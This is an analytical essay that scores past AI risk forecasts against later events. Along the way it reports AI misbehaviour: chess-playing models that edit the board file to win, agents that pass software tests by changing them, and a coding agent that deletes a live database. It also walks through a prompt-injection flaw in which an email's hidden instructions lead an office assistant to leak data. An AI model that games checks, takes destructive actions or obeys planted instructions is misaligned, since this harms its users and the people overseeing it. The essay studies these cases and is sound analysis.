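Awad and colleagues have a good reply to the complaint that their dilemma is rare. They write that a car must divide the risk of harm among the people on the road even when nobody has to die. Suppose a car overtaking a cyclist has a two-in-a-million chance of hitting the cyclist if it stays in its lane. Moving over would halve that risk but add a 0.5-in-a-million chance of a collision that injures a passenger. In a billion such manoeuvres, staying in the lane would injure 2,000 cyclists, while moving over would injure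 1,000 cyclists and 500 passengers. Moving over causes fewer injuries, but the German commission's argument requires that everyone's risk fall equally, and a passenger who never cycles would be at greater risk.

Uber's one-second delay was a decision of this kind. It protected people in and behind the car from unnecessary hard braking but put anyone in front of it at greater risk. An ethicist who had asked how sure a car should be before it brakes hard might have challenged the delay. The Moral Machine could not help answer that question, because its scenarios left no doubt about who was in the road or who would die. Awad and colleagues admit that these assumptions were unrealistic, but say they needed them to keep the project manageable. The defence therefore works better for research on distributing risk in general than for the experiment.

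Critics object that the dilemma took attention away from supervision and company conduct, which is Nordmann's point about scarce attention applied to cars. The dilemma did dominate popular discussion, but there is little evidence that it caused the failures in Tempe or San Francisco. Uber knew that operators used their phones, and it removed the second operator to put more cars on the road. Cruise's managers were worried about bad publicity. More articles about supervision might have led Arizona to regulate the tests, but Uber would have learned little from them.

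In Brey's terms, the dilemma belongs to the artifact level, because it concerns what rule the car should follow. Some of the failures also arose at that level, such as the lost tracking history and the mistaken pullover. But the application level includes the decisions to leave one person watching the road for hours, to skip the checks on that person, and to omit the dragging from a report. An assessor in 2016 could have examined these decisions without forecasting any new technology, by asking who would sit in the test cars, who would check on those people, and who would report a crash.

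## The three-level method applied to AI in 2019

Philip Brey helped apply his three-level method to AI seven years after publishing it. *Ethical Analysis of AI and Robotics Technologies* (Jansen, Brey et al., 2019) surveyed the field for SIENNA, the EU project that had adopted the method. Its forecast period was 20 years, to 2039, because a longer one would have been too speculative and a shorter one would have left little to anticipate. It concentrated on developments five to ten years ahead, from 2024 to 2029, so readers can now start checking its forecasts.

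### How the researchers worked

SIENNA's procedure had six steps at the time, and the researchers carried out five. They fixed the subject and scope, described AI and robotics at the three levels, and set out whom the technology might affect and how. They then identified the ethical issues and analysed each by asking which values conflicted and whose interests were at stake. They left the sixth step, recommendations, to a later report.

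Jansen and colleagues drew their evidence about the future from existing foresight studies, a small workshop and nine interviews with AI and robotics experts in late 2018. About 20 people attended each of two further workshops, in London and Uppsala, to discuss the ethical issues. But most of the material came from published work on the ethics of AI. ETICA had also relied on published work, and it found almost no issues in areas that ethicists had barely written about. Jansen and colleagues filled some of these gaps in the literature with checklists and their own reasoning.

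The researchers meant to identify issues without judging them or proposing solutions. They therefore left out Brey's evaluation stage, so a reader can't tell whether a talkative assistant that distracts drivers deserves as much attention as an autonomous weapon. They departed from this approach on long-term mass unemployment, which they call clearly undesirable. They say European states have a strong obligation to address it, and they discuss five responses, from retraining to a universal basic income.

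### Aims, techniques and general risks

At the technology level, the researchers examined what AI developers are trying to achieve, the techniques they use and the general risks that follow. One aim is system autonomy, which employers want because it saves labour. The researchers warned that it could cause unemployment, leave nobody clearly responsible for mistakes and reduce everyday contact between people, such as between customers and sales clerks. People might also lose skills they would need if the system failed.

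Some evidence of lost skills has since come from medicine, where the researchers had expected doctors to rely too much on AI. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths 28.4 per cent of the time before the clinics introduced an AI aid and 22.4 per cent of the time afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

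Another aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Drawing partly on five interviews, Jansen and colleagues thought it unlikely by 2039, and they discussed it in two paragraphs. They warned that conscious machines might suffer, that people might become economically obsolete, and that a machine with badly designed goals might harm anyone who got in its way. Self-improving machines might also change society in ways nobody could predict.

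The researchers also cited a larger survey, in which the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050. That estimate leaves a considerable chance of it arriving by 2039, so it was a weak reason to treat the subject so briefly. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of a minimal form of AGI before 2028 at 65 per cent.

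Of the techniques, the researchers wrote most about machine learning and machine ethics, the attempt to build moral reasoning into computers. They identified five problems with machine learning: bias, decisions that nobody can explain, unreliability, loss of privacy and unclear responsibility. On machine ethics, they pointed out that philosophers disagree about which moral theory is right, so a company that built one theory into a popular system could impose its values on other cultures.

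The general risks include deliberate misuse. The researchers expected criminals to use AI to write malicious software that escapes detection, to send personalised fraudulent messages to many more people, and to automate some of the steps in breaking into computer networks. They also warned that people would use faked images and videos to humiliate each other in private disputes.

### Products and uses

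At the product level, the researchers discussed seven kinds of AI system and ten kinds of robot. Their discussion of language systems mostly covered translation, speech recognition and text analysis. Translation programs, for instance, had translated the same gender-neutral Turkish pronoun as "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. Speech recognition worked less well for women and ethnic minorities, so their videos got worse automatic captions.

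At the application level, they covered thirteen areas of use for AI and ten for robots, then groups such as children and people with disabilities. In the media, they expected AI to spread false news and to show people mainly what they already believed. They thought that film studios might replace human actors with digital ones, and that small newsrooms might lose out to larger ones that could afford AI. In defence, they were most concerned about weapons in which an algorithm decides to kill. Such weapons might not be able to tell soldiers from civilians, and their speed might escalate a conflict before anyone could stop it.

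### Seven ways in which agents differ

The section on "intelligent agents" comes closest to the systems that companies are building today. Jansen and colleagues define an agent as an artificial entity that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. This definition is broad enough to include video game characters. Their other examples include smartphone assistants, customer service chatbots and virtual companions. They describe seven dimensions along which agents vary, rather than discussing each example in turn.

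Perceptibility is how easily people notice the agent. An agent that watches a shop unobserved threatens privacy, and people who suspect it is there may behave less freely. Engagement is how often the agent and its user exchange information. Frequent messages can distract a driver, while an agent that rarely makes contact is easy to forget, so it may collect information unnoticed.

Authority is the agent's power over what the user does. Some agents assist, some persuade, and some take control in certain circumstances. The researchers saw little harm in a fitness tracker that urges its owner to run another kilometre, but they worried about agents that recommend whom to date, which career to choose or how to vote. The Dutch data protection authority later tested several popular chatbots as voting advisers, ahead of the country's general election in October 2025. More than half the time, the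 chatbots recommended one of the same two parties, whatever views the user expressed.

Embodiment is whether the agent has a physical body, an animated one or none. Experiments had shown that this affects how much people trust an agent and how easily it persuades them. An animated carer on a screen might leave a patient lonelier than a robot would, but a robot might feel more intrusive. Sociability is how well the agent converses and otherwise behaves like a companion. Very sociable agents might deceive people with simulated emotions, take time away from friends, and leave users less able to deal with other people.

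Adaptivity, the capacity to learn new behaviour, makes an agent's actions harder to predict and responsibility for them harder to assign. Connectedness is how much the agent communicates with other people, agents and computers. The researchers noted that many agents sent what users said to servers in distant countries, which created risks to privacy and opportunities for hackers.

These dimensions are more useful than a list of values because a designer can change them. They also show that context matters. A chatty agent may be good company in a care home and dangerous in a car, although the researchers mention a proposal to use one to keep drivers of partly automated cars alert.

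The main weakness of the seven dimensions is that they leave out the range and effectiveness of an agent's actions, which the researchers mention only briefly at the end as another feature that may affect safety. This is probably the most important dimension for agents that can now run programs, spend money and delete files. The researchers also left out how long an agent works before anyone checks on it. Both omissions are understandable, since the assistants of 2019 mostly answered questions and set timers.

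### Scoring the warnings

The table covers the nine issues the researchers listed for agents, followed by a sample from elsewhere in their report. "Open" means that the evidence doesn't settle the matter and that 13 years of the forecast period remain.

| Issue | Warning in 2019 | Evidence by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents: autonomy and freedom | Agents may steer personal and political choices | Chatbots gave Dutch voters distorted advice in 2025 | Hit |
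| Agents: privacy | Agents may expose personal information | Private ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google searches in 2025 after users shared links to them | Hit |
| Agents: responsibility | It may be unclear who answers for learned behaviour | The European Commission abandoned its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, leaving the question largely to national law | Hit |
| Agents: safety | Agents may distract users or take harmful actions | A coding agent deleted a company's live database in 2025 | Hit, though the main example was distraction |
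| Agents: security | Hackers may exploit connected agents | Researchers showed in 2025 that an email could make an office assistant leak data | Hit, but vague |
| Agents: trust | Simulated emotions may deceive users | OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million people | Probably a hit |
| Agents: human dignity | Agents with authority may threaten it | No agreed way to tell | Too vague to score |
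| Agents: less social contact | Agents may replace human company | Many young people use AI companions, but nearly all have close friends | Open |
| Agents: social de-skilling | Users may lose social skills | No good long-term measurements | Open |
| AGI | Unlikely by 2039 | Some leading developers expect it within a few years | Open |
| Loss of professional skill | Doctors may rely too much on AI | Polish doctors found fewer growths when working without it | Probably a hit |
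| Misuse: hacking | AI may automate attacks on networks | Hackers used an AI agent for most of a spying campaign in 2025 | Hit |
| Misuse: faked images | People may use them to humiliate others | In early 2026 several governments acted against the chatbot Grok over sexualised pictures of real women and children | Hit, but already happening in 2019 |
| Mass unemployment | Low- and middle-skilled workers most at risk | US white-collar employment is below its earlier trend; the cause is uncertain | Open |
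| Defence | Soldiers may be overconfident in AI | Press reports partly blame over-reliance on AI for a strike on a school | Disputed |
| Media: digital actors | Studios may stop using human actors | Human actors still play nearly all leading roles | Open |
| Media: use of artists' and writers' work | Not mentioned in the media section | Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books | Miss |
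| Electricity use | Not among the general risks of AI | Data centres' demand for power is a political dispute in several countries | Miss |

Six of the nine issues for agents are hits or probable hits, and none is a false alarm. This result is less impressive than it looks, because labels such as "privacy" and "security" are so broad that a false alarm was almost impossible, and newspapers had already reported many of the problems before 2019. The specific warning about voting advice is better evidence of foresight than all the broad labels together.

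The EU project SHERPA produced a list with the same weakness. Stahl reports that its researchers interviewed 42 people in ten case studies and asked 250 experts for the three most important issues, receiving 41 usable answers. They identified 39 issues, from lack of privacy to the "awakening" of AI. One of them, "unintended, unforeseeable adverse impacts", is almost certain to occur. Stahl acknowledges that the issues vary greatly in how specific and likely they are. The list does include harm to the environment, which Jansen and colleagues left out of their general risks of AI.

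### Companions and jobs

The evidence on social contact is mixed. In November 2026, 404 Media reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, which is consistent with the 2019 warning, but this may be because lonely people are more likely to turn to AI. About 93 per cent of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so for most of them AI has not replaced human company. To find out whether AI companions cause loneliness, researchers would have to follow the same people over several years or randomly assign some of them to use a companion.

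Jansen and colleagues had another reason to expect harm. They assumed that, for the foreseeable future, AI would not come close to imitating the full range of human social abilities, so people who replaced human company with AI would be worse off. Chatbots now converse far better than they did in 2019, which makes them better company but also makes it more tempting to replace people with them.

The researchers collected estimates of unemployment that differed so widely that almost any outcome would match one of them. One much-cited study estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that automation could displace 15 per cent of jobs across 46 countries by 2030, within a range from almost none to 30 per cent. Other authors expected no net loss.

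The forecast of which workers would suffer is easier to test. Most of the studies found low- and middle-skilled workers most at risk and highly skilled workers fairly safe. The vulnerable group included some office workers, such as bookkeepers and financial analysts. In November 2026 Axios reported on a study by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market. The study found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

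The study names AI only as a possible cause. It attributes the gap to companies hiring fewer people, not to layoffs, and higher interest rates or excessive hiring during the pandemic could also have contributed. Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would be about 1 per cent of the roughly 160 million American jobs, far from mass unemployment. But if the pattern continues, the 2019 studies may have been too confident that educated workers were safe. Stahl noted in 2021 that the new fear about AI concerned better-paid, middle-class professions.

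### Maven and the decision to kill

Jansen and colleagues distinguished weapons in which an algorithm decides to use lethal force from military systems in which it does not, and considered the ethical issues less critical in the second group. They cited Peter Asaro, a scholar of military robotics, who thought some uses of AI in defence were reasonable, including software that filters surveillance data.

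The US-Israeli war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has made this division look less reassuring. According to Newsweek, Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

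Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. If a human did decide, the system was in the group the researchers considered less critical. But human approval protects civilians only if the person has the time and information to refuse. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, although many people can check different targets at once.

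The researchers had partly recognised the danger. When discussing AI's aims, they warned that soldiers might overestimate AI systems and take undue risks with other people's safety. In the section on defence, they wrote that military personnel must be well trained to understand the results. They could have discussed the danger further, because the Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage, and thousands of Google employees had protested against their company's part in it in 2018.

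They also gave two different assessments of hacking. At the technology level, they warned that AI would help to automate attacks. In the section on defence, they doubted that AI would make a radical difference, quoting Asaro's opinion that modest gains were unlikely to cause "a dramatic strategic shift". In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In April 2026, it restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear gain in finding them. It is still unclear whether Asaro was right about strategy, but the warning at the technology level has been the better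 guide to what hackers would do.

### Hidden instructions and unintended means

Two problems with today's agents are harder to find in the 2019 analysis. The first is that an agent may obey instructions hidden in something it reads. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and documents. An attacker could send the user an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the user later asked a question, Copilot might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send confidential information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

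Jansen and colleagues came close to predicting this in three places. They warned that planning software might be unable to judge whether its input was trustworthy, which would make it easier to manipulate. They cited no source for this, so it may be their own reasoning. Under language systems, they described research showing that voice assistants would obey sounds that people nearby could not recognise as speech. Under smart homes, they added that malicious voice commands could lead to theft.

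The section on agents, however, mentions only "hacking". A designer who read that section alone would have thought of passwords and encryption, which don't stop an attack through an email that the agent is allowed to read. The warning deserves partial credit, but it would have been much stronger if the researchers had combined the three passages and asked what would happen when one system could plan, understand language and act.

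The other problem is that an agent may achieve its goal in a way its user didn't intend. In February 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported an experiment in which AI models had to beat a strong chess program. Some edited the file that recorded the positions of the pieces, giving themselves a winning position. An agent used at work could similarly pass a software test by changing the test.

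The researchers discussed badly designed goals only in connection with superintelligence, using Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that kills people because they get in the way of its making paperclips. They explained that some systems learn through rewards and punishments, but their sections on machine learning, safety and agents don't mention that such a system might earn the reward without doing the task. They therefore associated the problem with machines they didn't expect by 2039, and missed that ordinary, much weaker agents could already have it.

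### Where a general-purpose model belongs

In 2019 it was reasonable to treat machine learning as a technology and a translation program as one of its products, because engineers usually trained a separate system for each task. Companies now train one large model that can translate, recognise objects in photographs, analyse data, hold an emotional conversation and act as an agent. Jansen and colleagues put these abilities into five product categories, each with its own list of issues. Similar models also control some robots, but the researchers analysed robotics separately from AI.

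Such a model is a product by Brey's definition, because a company makes it and sells access to it. But thousands of other companies build products on it, so a flaw in the model can appear in nearly all of them. This makes the flaw resemble a generic issue, which belongs at the technology level. The EU's AI Act avoids the choice by treating general-purpose models as a separate category, with obligations that began to apply in August 2025.

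The researchers had an early example in GPT-2, a model that could write passages of text on almost any subject. OpenAI had announced it six months before they finished. They mention it under misuse, as a possible source of false news stories, but not as a new kind of product.

The boundaries were already causing difficulty in 2019. The researchers discussed faked videos under misuse, democracy and the media. They moved some military software into the section on robots because ethicists usually debated the two together. Repeating a topic in this way is harmless, but splitting one problem across the levels, as happened with hidden instructions, can prevent anyone from seeing the whole problem.

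An assessor could keep the three levels and also ask who can fix each issue. For hidden instructions, the model's developer can train it to distinguish the user's requests from text written by strangers. The company that builds an office assistant can prevent it from sending data outside the organisation. The user can decide not to connect it to a mailbox. None of these measures is fully reliable, so all three groups need the warning. Sorting issues this way also makes it less important to decide whether the model is a technology or a product.

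### Influence on the EU

Jansen and colleagues promised that a later SIENNA report would make considered moral judgements about the issues they had found. Brey, Jansen and colleagues (2020) wrote that report, *An Ethical framework for the development and use of AI and robotics*. They decided not to propose their own general principles, arguing that recent guidelines from Europe, the OECD and China already largely agreed. Instead, they adopted, with minor changes, seven requirements from the European Commission's expert group on AI, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. They concentrated on how developers, companies, governments and teachers could put such principles into practice.

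The expert group published its requirements in April 2019, four months before SIENNA's ethical analysis, which cites them. The EU therefore influenced SIENNA's general principles, not the reverse. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, also refers to the expert group's principles in its preamble, so a resemblance between the Act and SIENNA's work would be little evidence that SIENNA influenced the law.

There is better evidence of influence on research. Brey and colleagues originally included "ethics by design", in which engineers build ethical requirements into each stage of development, but later moved it to another SIENNA report. In November 2021 the European Commission drew on the work of SIENNA and SHERPA to publish guidance on ethics by design for researchers seeking EU funding for AI projects. Applicants who follow it have to consider ethical requirements before they build anything, as Brey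 had wanted. But the guidance is organised around general principles, so it is evidence that the project's later practical work had an effect, and only weak evidence that its forecasts about agents did.

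## Early warnings about language models

In February 2019, OpenAI warned about misuse of GPT-2 and held back the full version, partly for fear of false news stories, a risk the SIENNA researchers later mentioned. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts the next word in a text. A model that does this well can write articles, emails and computer code. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a longer list of risks in December 2021. ChatGPT brought language models into mass use in November 2022, so we can now compare both warnings with how people have used the models.

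### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had learned from eight million web pages and could continue an opening passage for a page or more, although it usually needed a few attempts and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. The company feared that people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, post abusive or faked content on social media, and produce spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. It therefore published only a much smaller version. It called this an experiment because it was not sure the decision was right and knew other researchers could reproduce the model.

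The February version was about 8 per cent of the size of the full model. OpenAI published a version about a quarter of the full size in May, one about half the full size in August, and the full model in November. Between releases, it shared larger versions with selected partners and looked for signs of misuse. It also asked experts what uses it might be missing, since anyone who downloaded a version could run it in private.

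After six months, OpenAI had found no malicious uses of GPT-2, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI's partners reported that the model's articles could be as credible as those in the New York Times and were very difficult to detect. OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. When it released the full model itself in November, it said it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse.

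If people can't recognise machine-written text, a failure to find any misuse is weak evidence that there was none. In October 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used GPT-2 to submit 1,001 comments on a health insurance proposal to a US government website. The website accepted the comments, and their origin might have gone unnoticed if Weiss had not then told officials to disregard them.

Critics of OpenAI pointed out that people had been faking pictures with Photoshop for years. Others complained that outsiders couldn't check the company's claims, or called the warning hype. A defence in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to allow time for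 testing, preparing against misuse and letting society adapt. It recommends letting a neutral third party choose who gets early access, because auditors chosen by the company may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 itself was probably a false alarm. Delaying the release probably prevented little harm, because anyone could download the full model a year before the 2020 US presidential election, and no wave of machine-written propaganda is known to have followed. But OpenAI was also warning about large language models in general, and its warning was much more accurate about GPT-2's successors.

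### Ten risks that nobody had yet observed

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks. They marked 11 as "observed", including offensive language and leaks of private data, and 10 as "anticipated", meaning that more work was needed to establish how likely they were and in what circumstances. They explained how each group of risks arises and illustrated most of the risks with an invented exchange. In the example for fraud, a model tries to get a woman's bank details by posing as a relative planning a birthday present.

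The table gives the first well-documented occurrence of each anticipated risk. A "partial hit" means that only part of the predicted problem has occurred.

| Anticipated risk | First well-documented occurrence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly inferring private facts about people | None outside research. In 2023 researchers in Zurich showed that GPT-4 could infer traits such as location from Reddit comments, with up to 85 per cent accuracy | Tests only |
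| Leaking or inferring sensitive information | By 2022 the coding assistant Copilot had revealed working access keys to online services | Partial hit: leaked, not inferred |
| Cheaper and more effective disinformation | In May 2024 OpenAI reported five covert influence campaigns that had used its models, apparently without gaining much of an audience from them | Partial hit: cheaper, not clearly more effective |
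| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | In 2023 a romance scammer sent a target a message containing a chatbot's disclaimer that it had no feelings | Hit |
| Code for cyber attacks | In January 2023 security researchers found people on criminal forums sharing malicious programs written with ChatGPT | Hit |
| Surveillance and censorship | In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for reporting protests to the Chinese authorities | Hit |
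| Unsafe reliance on humanlike systems | In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, which his widow blamed | Hit, though the cause is hard to prove |
| Exploiting users' trust | In 2025 researchers found companion apps using guilt to keep users from ending conversations | Partial hit: manipulation, but not to obtain private information |
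| Greater inequality and worse jobs | In 2023 economists found that freelancers in writing-related work on one large website earned about 5 per cent less after ChatGPT's release | Partial hit: the effect on overall inequality is unclear |
| Undermining creative work | In February 2023 the magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting stories for a time because of a flood of machine-written ones | Partial hit: lost income is hard to show |

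Four of the ten are hits, five are partial hits, and one has occurred only in tests. Precision is therefore 40 per cent, or 90 per cent if partial hits count.

The labels separate the 11 risks already observed in 2021 from the 10 that Weidinger and colleagues anticipated. A scorer can therefore leave out the known problems, which take no foresight to name. The labels also record what the researchers believed at the time. Without them, a scorer would have had to count all 21 risks, and the list would have scored at least 52 per cent even if none of the anticipated risks had occurred. Counted that way, it would now score between 71 and 95 per cent. SIENNA's list of issues for agents had no such labels, so a scorer has to search old newspapers to find out which of its warnings were new.

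The labels also have a weakness, because the researchers never said whether a risk counts as "observed" once it has been successfully demonstrated or only once it has harmed someone. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a revision of their earlier work, moved disinformation from "anticipated" to "observed". The evidence was that readers could not tell machine-written fake news from the human kind, and that a student had made headlines with a blog post by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. Neither was a real disinformation campaign. Nearly all ten anticipated risks have now been observed if a successful demonstration is enough, but far fewer if someone must have been harmed.

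They also gave no probabilities or dates. They left out risks that depended on abilities several years away, which implies a forecast period of a few years. Most of the occurrences in the table came within four years. In 2022 they correctly predicted that more of the anticipated risks would be observed.

Other researchers found the taxonomy useful but broad. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) argues that such taxonomies map possible harms well, but that a company can't use them to judge how dangerous its own product is, since a false statement matters more in an answer about politics than in a short story. *The AI risk repository* (2024) used the taxonomy as the starting point for the categories in its database. This shows that the taxonomy influenced research, but not that it influenced any product.

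Weidinger and colleagues expected to miss some risks, and they deliberately excluded models that combine language with pictures or sound. They therefore did not cover the fake videos and cloned voices that worried people most before the 2024 elections.

### The elections of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said AI was amplifying them. Dozens of countries were about to hold elections, and many journalists and officials expected voters to face large numbers of convincing fakes.

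The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested this fear in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which examined every case Wired had collected of AI-made political content from the year's elections. In 39 of the 78, nobody was trying to deceive. A candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used an AI copy of his voice to speak to voters. For the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the US election, found ordinary edited or mislabelled media seven times as often as AI fakes.

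The most famous case was a January 2024 phone message in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact, the message's maker said it took 20 minutes and cost a dollar. The consultant who ordered it faced a $6 million fine, and the trick was not repeated. The fine may have deterred imitators, but a human impersonator could have recorded the same message, and rules against such calls already existed.

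These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed, and OpenAI's partners had found as early as 2019 that machine-written text was hard to detect. The counts also don't measure how the fakes affected votes. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the result. His party came second, and nobody knows whether it would have won without the recording.

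Evidence from 2025 is consistent with the 2024 counts. In *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive deepfakes were only a fraction of the political deepfakes circulating online, even during elections. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 per cent of the vote. The US midterm elections of November 2026 are too recent for researchers to have studied them thoroughly.

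The prediction that AI fakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections could be checked once the year was over, and it was a false alarm. The prediction that AI will one day seriously damage an election can't be refuted, because it has no deadline. Testing it would require a deadline and a specific outcome, such as a court annulling a national election by 2030 because of AI fakes.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that fakes were always cheap, that getting people to see them is the hard part, and that people mostly believe fakes that confirm what they already think. Better pictures change none of this, so they don't think harm from fakes is just a matter of time. Their argument is convincing for fake pictures and recordings but weaker for conversation. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues suggested that language models might make interactive, personalised disinformation affordable. In December 2025 Hause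 Lin and colleagues reported in Nature that talking to a chatbot moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points on a 100-point scale of support for a candidate. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about four points. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and a campaign would first have to persuade voters to do so.

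### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it also considered too dangerous to release widely. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

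The 2021 exchange in which someone asks a model for a program to attack the Panama Canal's computers was invented. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report, which treated AI's risks to computer security as largely hypothetical in 2025, described real incidents in 2026.

Some people outside Anthropic were sceptical. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one who thought that it "smells overhyped" and objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Critics of OpenAI had made the same complaint in 2019. This time, however, a government body, Britain's AI Security Institute, did test the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But, as Quinn reported, the institute couldn't say whether the model would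 succeed against well-defended systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats exploiting a flaw, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack, as a distinct skill. Epoch combined about 15 tests, most of them of this skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide margin of error of three to 13 months ahead.

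The other skill, finding flaws in the first place, is harder to measure. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But spending on the search rose sharply at the same time, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms overall and better judgement about which flaws are serious.

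### Warning before and after measurement

OpenAI had measured GPT-2's ability to predict and continue text, and its partners had measured how credible the results were. Nobody had measured whether the text would help a swindler or a propagandist, or whether the need to write it themselves had been holding them back. Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence suggests that writing wasn't what held propagandists back. Anthropic's tests were much closer to the feared harm, because a working attack on a web browser is most of what a criminal needs. But the tests didn't show how many criminals would use the model or how well their targets would defend themselves.

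Measurement also made the warning easier to act on. In 2019 the public could do little except become more sceptical of what they read, as OpenAI advised. A software company that learns of a specific flaw can fix it. Each fix is better evidence that a problem was averted than anything from the GPT-2 release, although it doesn't prove that an attacker would have found the flaw.

A warning based on measurements has the disadvantage of coming late. Mythos Preview already existed, and if it was seven months ahead of the trend, an average leading model would probably match it by about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already available, was two to three months ahead of the trend. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Software companies therefore had about two months of exclusive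 access. Weidinger and colleagues had given them more than four years' notice that language models might help attackers, but the companies could not tell from that warning which programs to repair.

An assessor can guess early that an ability will matter, then measure it as it develops. The AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, when those skills were still weak. It could start that early only because people already suspected that they would become dangerous. By early 2026, anyone who extended the trend in such tests would have expected a model as good at exploiting flaws as Mythos Preview, but about seven months later than it arrived. Seven months is a large error for a company with software to repair, but the warnings of 2019 and 2021 gave no date.

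## Engineers' early warnings about software agents

Most of the risks that Weidinger and colleagues listed in 2021 concern what a language model writes or what people do with it. An agent can also do damage that nobody wanted while carrying out an ordinary request. Long before companies sold such agents, computer scientists described two ways this could happen, and both have since occurred. An agent might destroy something valuable because its instructions didn't mention it, or it might pass the test for success without doing the work.

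### Deleting files to free disk space

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni imagined a user who asks a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent. The agent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape. Weld and Etzioni were computer scientists at the University of Washington, where Etzioni was already building agents for Unix computers. Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They concluded that an agent should sometimes refuse an order.

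They proposed giving the agent two kinds of rule. If a condition is true when the agent starts, a "dont-disturb" rule requires it to be true after every step of the agent's plan, while a "restore" rule lets the agent make it false along the way but requires it to be true when the plan ends.

Suppose the disk is 93 per cent full, and a document called paper.tex takes up 4 per cent of the disk. A dont-disturb rule requires every file to be on the disk or on tape. The document is only on the disk, and the agent considers three plans.

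| Plan | On the disk afterwards? | On tape afterwards? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete paper.tex | No | No | Reaches the goal but breaks the rule |
| Copy paper.tex to tape, then delete it | No | Yes | Reaches the goal and keeps the rule |
| Do nothing | Yes | No | Keeps the rule, but the disk stays 93 per cent full |

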